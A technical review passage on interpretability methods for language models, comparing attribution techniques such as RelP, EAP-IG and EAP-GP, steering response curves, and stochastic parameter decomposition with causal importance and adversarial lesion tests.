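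Because RelP fixes the attention weights, it assigns no credit to a component that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends.

Arora and colleagues also tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using individual neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested circuits on 40 further pairs for each of four sentence types. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and lesioning those neurons removed nearly all of that preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for comparable results, although it used ten backward passes to RelP's one. RelP also did better when they used a baseline of zero, which doesn't require matched pairs, and when they ranked connections between neurons.

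These results favour RelP over the common path methods, but they do not rule out better path methods. Arora and colleagues point out that integrated gradients can be inaccurate in deep models when it uses few steps, and they did not test conductance.

### Newer results on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most successful entries in a competition on MIB combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable contributions. Both strategies reduce noise in the scores, which suggests that noise was a larger problem than the choice of path.

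Interactions between components are another problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for them, and compares it with exact measurements of single lesions, which attribution patching approximates. Across twelve combinations of models and tasks, JuntaLearner's circuits were better on several overall measures of faithfulness and of the damage done by removing the circuit. Even perfect estimates of single-lesion effects would therefore not have produced the best circuits on those measures.

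In the same comparison, which method did better depended on the score. MAttr, a competing method, had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. But its CMD was far worse, averaging about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

### Bending the path around flat stretches

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging along a straight line only partly solves the saturation problem. On the task with Mary and John, they tracked the derivative for one connection along the EAP-IG path. It was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and changed only in between.

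Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model determine the path. It starts from the actual signal and takes five steps, each in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output at the baseline. They compared three methods on GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the connections corrupted:

| Method | Faithfulness, Mary and John | Faithfulness, comparing years | Time, Mary and John |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
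| Single derivative | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

EAP-GP did best on all six tasks in the study, though by small margins on some. Its 80% on the task with Mary and John is close to what Hanna and colleagues achieved with real lesions.

The explanation for this improvement is less convincing. A flat stretch does not distort a path integral, because the output isn't changing there and no part should receive credit for that stretch. In the example with "are" and "is", the last two of the five derivatives are nearly zero, which is correct. Flat stretches cause trouble only because they use up steps, and taking more steps would solve that on a straight path too.

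EAP-GP is also not a path method in the mathematical sense. Like EAP-IG, it multiplies an average derivative by the total change in the signal, so the scores need not add up to the change in the output. Each step has length one, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the last step ends at the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, whereas a numerical estimate of an integral should improve with more steps. The method may be good at finding informative states, but its success is not evidence that a curved path divides credit more correctly.

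### States the model does not normally enter

A stronger objection to path methods is that the intermediate states are unlike anything the model normally processes. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined integrated gradients that scale a whole text up from zero. They asked which words led a small Llama model to predict that a person is "liberal". A single derivative identified "Columbia", the name of a university, but integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the first few words of the text.

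The researchers traced this to the start of the path. At about 1% of full strength, the text is almost indistinguishable from an empty input, and the model concentrates on the earliest positions whatever they contain. The derivatives there are also large, so they dominate the integral. Further along the path, words such as "and" often received the most credit.

Liu and colleagues then compared attribution methods on six models and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation from German. They zeroed the 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest scores and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger drop means that the tokens with the highest scores were more important to the prediction.

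| Model | Stories, integrated gradients | Stories, single derivative | Translation, integrated gradients | Translation, single derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

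Integrating gradients along the path gave clearly worse results than using one derivative at the actual input in about half of the comparisons, and better results in one. Liu and colleagues' own methods, which also use one derivative at the actual input, significantly outperformed the better of these two methods in 10 of the 12 cases. Integrated gradients did better in one exception, translation with Gemma-3 4B.

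The size of the difference depends on how tokens are removed. When the researchers replaced tokens with a padding symbol instead of zeros, integrated gradients and the single derivative became almost equal on both Gemma models, including in the exceptional case. On the Llama models, the single derivative still did better.

Coarse steps may also have hurt integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues used twenty points, from 5% to 100% of full strength in steps of 5%, so none was near 1%. That region can matter because language models normalise a signal by dividing it by its own size, so shrinking the signal has little effect until almost nothing is left. For a single value scaled from 0 to 1, the normalised output is t/√(t² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.00001, the output has reached 99.8% of its final value by t = 0.05, and derivatives at the twenty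 points would account for only about 0.5% of the change.

One reply to the objection is to choose a better baseline. EAP-IG moves between two complete sentences, so it avoids the nearly empty input. However, its intermediate inputs are still blends that correspond to no actual word. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also notes that EAP-IG needs a corrupted input that matches the original position by position. Many texts have no obvious counterpart like this.

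Another reply is to bend the path so that it stays closer to normal inputs. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren adapted integrated gradients to words, which form a discrete set with no valid inputs between them. Conductance partly addresses the problem, although its intermediate inputs may still be abnormal.

The objection about abnormal states also applies to complete lesions. Liu and colleagues judged the methods using texts with a fifth of their tokens set to zero, which are unusual inputs. A model with 98% of its connections corrupted is also in an unusual state. Path methods add more abnormal states, but avoiding such states altogether would mean giving up lesions as well.

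### Measured response curves

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) recorded models' output directly while gradually moving the internal state after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed over most of the line, then changed sharply at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models, and untrained models had none. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way.

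Such boundaries are a problem for methods that use few steps. If the whole change in the output occurs in a stretch covering 2% of the path, five evenly spaced derivatives will miss it about nine times out of ten. When one of the five falls inside that stretch, the estimate will be about ten times too large.

The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues found when they scaled individual neurons do not contradict this result, because the team measured the contributions of single downstream units, which can change smoothly even if the model's final answer switches suddenly.

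Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in Llama 3.1 by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) similarly scaled attention heads by factors from 0 to 3 to test whether the effect of a complete lesion builds up gradually.

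Most other response curves come from steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal state to change its behaviour. The model is intact at a strength of zero, and no strength corresponds to fully removing a part, so these curves do not follow the path of a graded lesion. But they show how the output responds to changes of different sizes.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak steering had hardly any effect, while strong steering made the text repetitive or meaningless. Most responses were either mostly on topic or completely derailed, and the strength at which they broke down differed greatly between features. An average over such responses can decline smoothly even though few are half-derailed, so a smooth average curve is weak evidence that a component has a graded effect on any single input.

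*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also found thresholds. As the steering strength increased, the models first changed their behaviour, then reached a useful range, and finally stopped producing sensible text. In the Qwen2.5 models, strengths of 0.03 or more produced Chinese words related to the intended emotion.

The shape of the curve also depends on which outcome is being attributed. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), stronger steering tended to increase the intended trait, but beyond a point it made the text less fluent and less responsive to instructions. A score combining all three was highest at moderate strengths.

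### What an all-or-none test can measure

The circuit benchmarks test path methods with complete lesions. Every connection in a circuit keeps its full signal, and every connection outside it gets the corrupted one. The methods are therefore scored on how well they predict the effects of binary removal, even if they use graded changes to make their predictions.

This kind of test can't settle the disagreement over F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7). Only a circuit with both components produces any output, so MIB would give the same score to a method that divides the credit 0.75 to 0.25, one that divides it equally, and one that gives it all to component 2. MIB also doesn't test whether the shares add up to the output, because it uses only the ranking of the components.

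Methods that find useful circuits can credit different components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. On the same input, the two methods' scores for attention heads and blocks of neurons had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Lesioning a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than lesioning other tasks' EAP-IG circuits. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

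Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) nevertheless applied EAP-IG to five models in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* and concluded that language and arithmetic rely on largely separate circuits. They ranked connections instead of whole units, which may explain why they found more separation than *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did. But they used only one attribution method, and RelP might have given a different result. They also caution that faithfulness scores can become misleadingly large when a model performs almost equally well on the actual and corrupted inputs, because the formula divides by the difference in performance.

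A direct test of graded credit would weaken several components by different amounts and compare the results with each method's shares. In the running example, the Aumann–Shapley shares correctly predict that weakening component 1 to 0.7 does more damage than weakening component 2 to 0.7, while equal shares cannot distinguish the two cases. But multiplying each Aumann–Shapley share by its component's level and adding the results gives predicted outputs of 0.775 and 0.925, when the actual outputs are 0 and 0.4. Predicting the size of the damage from any method's shares would require a model of the response curve.

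## Requiring the output to survive every partial lesion

Path methods use graded lesions to divide an outcome among components that the experimenter has already chosen. Graded lesions can also test whether a network needs a component. If it doesn't, weakening that component by any amount should leave the output unchanged, even when other unneeded components are weakened by any amount too. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) use this test to find the components themselves. They split a network's weights into small pieces and adjust the pieces until the output on each input depends on as few of them as possible.

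### Causal importance

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming signals by a matrix of weights, W. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ Uc Vcᵀ.

Subcomponent c measures how well the incoming signals match one pattern, Vc, and adds a proportional amount of a second pattern, Uc, to the layer's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a layer can perform more functions than it has neurons. A lesion multiplies the subcomponent by a participation level m, so its baseline contribution is zero.

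For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is the lowest level it may take:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

The output must stay approximately the same for every combination of r values. A subcomponent with g = 1 must remain at full strength, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can take any level.

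The allowed levels form a box inside the cube of participation levels. An earlier paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), stated the condition in terms of monotonic ablation curves. Such a curve starts at the intact network, never raises a level, and ends at a network that retains only the components in use. The output must stay the same along every such curve. Each point in the box lies on one of these curves, since one can lower the levels to that point and then continue to the far corner, so the output must be constant throughout the box. Unlike a path method's shares, this condition does not depend on a chosen route.

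### A failure that complete removal hides

Let the output be 10 + 4·s1 − 4·s2, so that two components cancel each other in the intact system:

| s1 | s2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 |

An experimenter who compares the intact system with one that lacks both components finds no difference and may conclude that neither matters. Weakening both at the same rate doesn't reveal the mistake, but removing half of component 1 alone does, because the output falls to 8.

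*Interpretability in Parameter Space* shows how a decomposition could exploit this gap. Suppose someone invents an expert network for each task, unrelated to how the original network works, and adds a last component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components add up to the original weights, and on each task one expert alone reproduces the output. This decomposition would pass a test that only removes all the other components at once, but it would fail if a second expert were left switched on.

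Testing all four binary combinations would also have caught the cancelling pair, since removing component 1 alone lowers the output to 6. For other functions, even a full set of binary lesions is not enough. If the output is |2s − 1|, it equals 1 whether the component is intact or gone, but 0 at half strength. Binary results fully determine a multilinear outcome, so partial lesions add information to a complete set of binary ones only when the outcome is nonlinear in some component's strength.

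### The training loop

Nobody can run a network at every point in the box, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample points at random. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and record its outputs and the signals entering each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, calculate how well the signals match Vc, and pass the result to a small neural network that predicts g.
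3. Draw each r uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes each level m uniform between g and 1, and rebuild the weight matrices at these levels.
4. Run the rebuilt network and compare its outputs with the original ones.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce the total loss.

The loss has four terms:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
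- Stochastic reconstruction is the difference in output when every matrix has random levels.
- Layerwise reconstruction is the same difference with random levels in one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
- Importance minimality is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, for some positive power p.

Without the last term, the small networks could set every g to 1 and match the output perfectly. The penalty pushes each g down until a lower value would damage the output. Even a subcomponent with a g of 0 is partly switched on in almost every draw, so training can still raise its g if 0 is too low.

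The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* used gradient attributions to estimate which components were in use, and the researchers had to specify in advance how many there would be. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the attributions because they are often poor approximations of the effects of lesions.

### Networks with known mechanisms

The first tests used toy networks small enough for the researchers to work out the correct pieces themselves. One network compresses five input features into a layer of two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column of weights, so the correct decomposition has five pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns, to three decimal places in direction and within 1% in length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The older method had made the pieces about 10% too short.

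The researchers then inserted a matrix that passes the two numbers on unchanged. Their method found exactly two pieces in it, whereas a method that always gains by adding pieces would keep splitting it. The older method failed on this network.

A harder network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. The method found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, each serving one function. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single large component. The older method had divided that matrix into about 100 pieces. They did not know beforehand which answer was right, so this matrix is a weaker test than the others.

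The method also worked when the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers, but the results depended on the random starting point. Each piece the method finds lies within a single matrix, so someone has to group the pieces that belong to one mechanism. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew the groups.

### Extension to transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the original version, a subcomponent's importance depends only on the signals at one position in the text. If a sentence contains the word "bank" twice, both occurrences may get the same importance although only one matters for the next word. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network that also uses the signals at other positions.

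They tested it on a two-layer transformer they had trained to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that followed it. This task requires moving information between positions in two steps. The decomposition recovered both steps, using one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing the directions of the subcomponents specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. But two sentences constrain the weights very little. Christensen and Smith warn that the decomposition can write new computations into weights that the sentences don't use. To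 discourage this, they added losses that mask only some of the layers at a time.

### An adversary that searches for the worst lesion

Random sampling leaves most of the box untested. If 1,000 subcomponents are each set to a random level between 0 and 1, their average level falls between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 99.9% of draws. Sampling therefore almost never tests the state in which all of them are gone, which is the state described by an explanation that lists only the important subcomponents.

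Christensen and Smith dealt with this by adding a loss in which every level equals its g. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, advise against relying on that test. A decomposition can easily learn to match the output at one chosen point, so a match isn't evidence that its pieces reflect how the network works. They instead added an adversary that starts from some set of r values and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases the difference in output. A decomposition trained without the adversary did much worse when the r values were small.

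They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text with the subcomponents at various levels. They also report how much of its original training the model had needed to predict equally well:

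| Levels of the subcomponents | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at 1 | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| At 1 if g is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 12% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9% |

Late in training a model's loss falls very slowly, so these small differences in loss correspond to a lot of training. When only the subcomponents with some importance are kept, this model's loss rises to what it was after about an eighth of its training.

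The adversary does far more damage, and the damage grows with the length of the search:

| Steps of the adversary's search | Divergence from the original predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 320 steps the lesioned model gives almost no probability to words the original model expects. The adversary can lower a subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allows, so many of the predicted importances are wrong when taken together. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as a failure and think a better adversary during training could reduce it.

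The failure matters more because the network that predicts the importances is so large. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. A predictor that large could in principle do some of the computation itself by choosing a convenient set of pieces for each input. Requiring the output to hold throughout the box is meant to prevent this, but the decomposition meets that requirement only against a weak adversary.

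Bushnaq and colleagues also found that different random seeds gave only partly similar subcomponents. The best matches had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 1 for identical ones. They doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

### Decomposing only what one kind of text needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by decomposing only the weights the network needs for a chosen set of texts. The rest of each weight matrix goes into one large leftover component. On the chosen texts, an adversary removes anywhere from 0 to 100% of each leftover component, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without relying on it. On all other texts, the leftover components stay intact.

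They used the same four-layer model and about 7% of the computation to extract 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

In a 12-layer model, they looked for the weights that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one phrase erased that completion and barely changed the model's predictions elsewhere. Swapping the output patterns of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete each phrase with the other's abbreviation. The swap is better evidence than another successful removal, because training had not optimised for swaps. When they decomposed the model on the two phrases alone, as Christensen and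 Smith had done with their two sentences, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had strong side effects on other text.

### Components that cancel and noise that adds up

In the example with the output 10 + 4·s1 − 4·s2, both components get a g of 1, because weakening either one alone changes the output. This may seem too strict, since an explanation that leaves out both still predicts the output correctly.

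Bushnaq and colleagues use the strict requirement, which counts components 1 and 2 as important, because they want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. Suppose the explanation of the first input left out both components, and a second input needs component 1 but not component 2. A network built from everything in the two explanations would then include component 1 without component 2, and its output on the first input would be 14 instead of 10.

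The test's result also depends on how the system is divided into components. If the pair counts as one component with a single level s, the output is 10 + 4s − 4s, which is always 10, and g can be 0. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that lesioning subcomponents separately and grouping them afterwards makes the test stricter than it needs to be, and they don't know how much this matters in practice. The Aumann–Shapley shares of the separate components, 4 and −4, add up to the merged component's share of 0.

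Accumulated noise is a stronger reason to relax the test. Networks that pack many functions into few neurons get a little interference from each function that is not in use. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add 0.001 or −0.001 to the output, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.1, and setting each piece to a random level typically changes the output by about 0.06. An adversary that removes only the negative pieces raises the output by about 5, nearly 100 times the change from a typical random lesion, even though no single piece does anything useful.

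To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same r values for every text in a batch. It then has to find faults that affect many texts and can't tune its lesion to the noise in one. The divergence of 40.2 occurred under this restriction, with 128 texts in the batch, so noise in individual texts is unlikely to explain all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand, but suggest that a decomposition should survive the lesions people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

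### Dispensable components can still have a share

Causal importances do not divide the output among the components. For F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7), weakening either component lowers the output, so both get a g of 1. These values add up to 2, twice the output, and because they are equal, they don't reflect the difference between the Aumann–Shapley shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

Backups show a deeper difference. For G = min(1, s1 + s2), where either component is enough, the Aumann–Shapley shares are 0.5 each. The output stays at 1 throughout the box if g1 and g2 add up to at least 1, which leaves many possible answers. The penalty on importance then decides between them:

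| Power p in the penalty | Cost of g = (1, 0) | Cost of g = (0.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 |

A power of 2 favours an equal split, while a power of 0.4 favours calling one component essential and the other dispensable. In the 2026 work, Bushnaq and colleagues start training at 2 and gradually lower the power to 0.4, so the penalty ends up favouring the unequal split. Which of two equal backups counts as dispensable could then depend on the random starting point.

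A g of 1 also doesn't mean that removing that component alone would change the output. In the one-sided answer, component 1 has to stay at full strength only because component 2 can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a network may repair itself after losing a subcomponent that their method identifies as important.

Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition may miss redundant mechanisms, because a fraction of them is enough to reproduce the output. The risk may be greater in their targeted version, where the leftover component absorbs whatever the chosen texts don't require.
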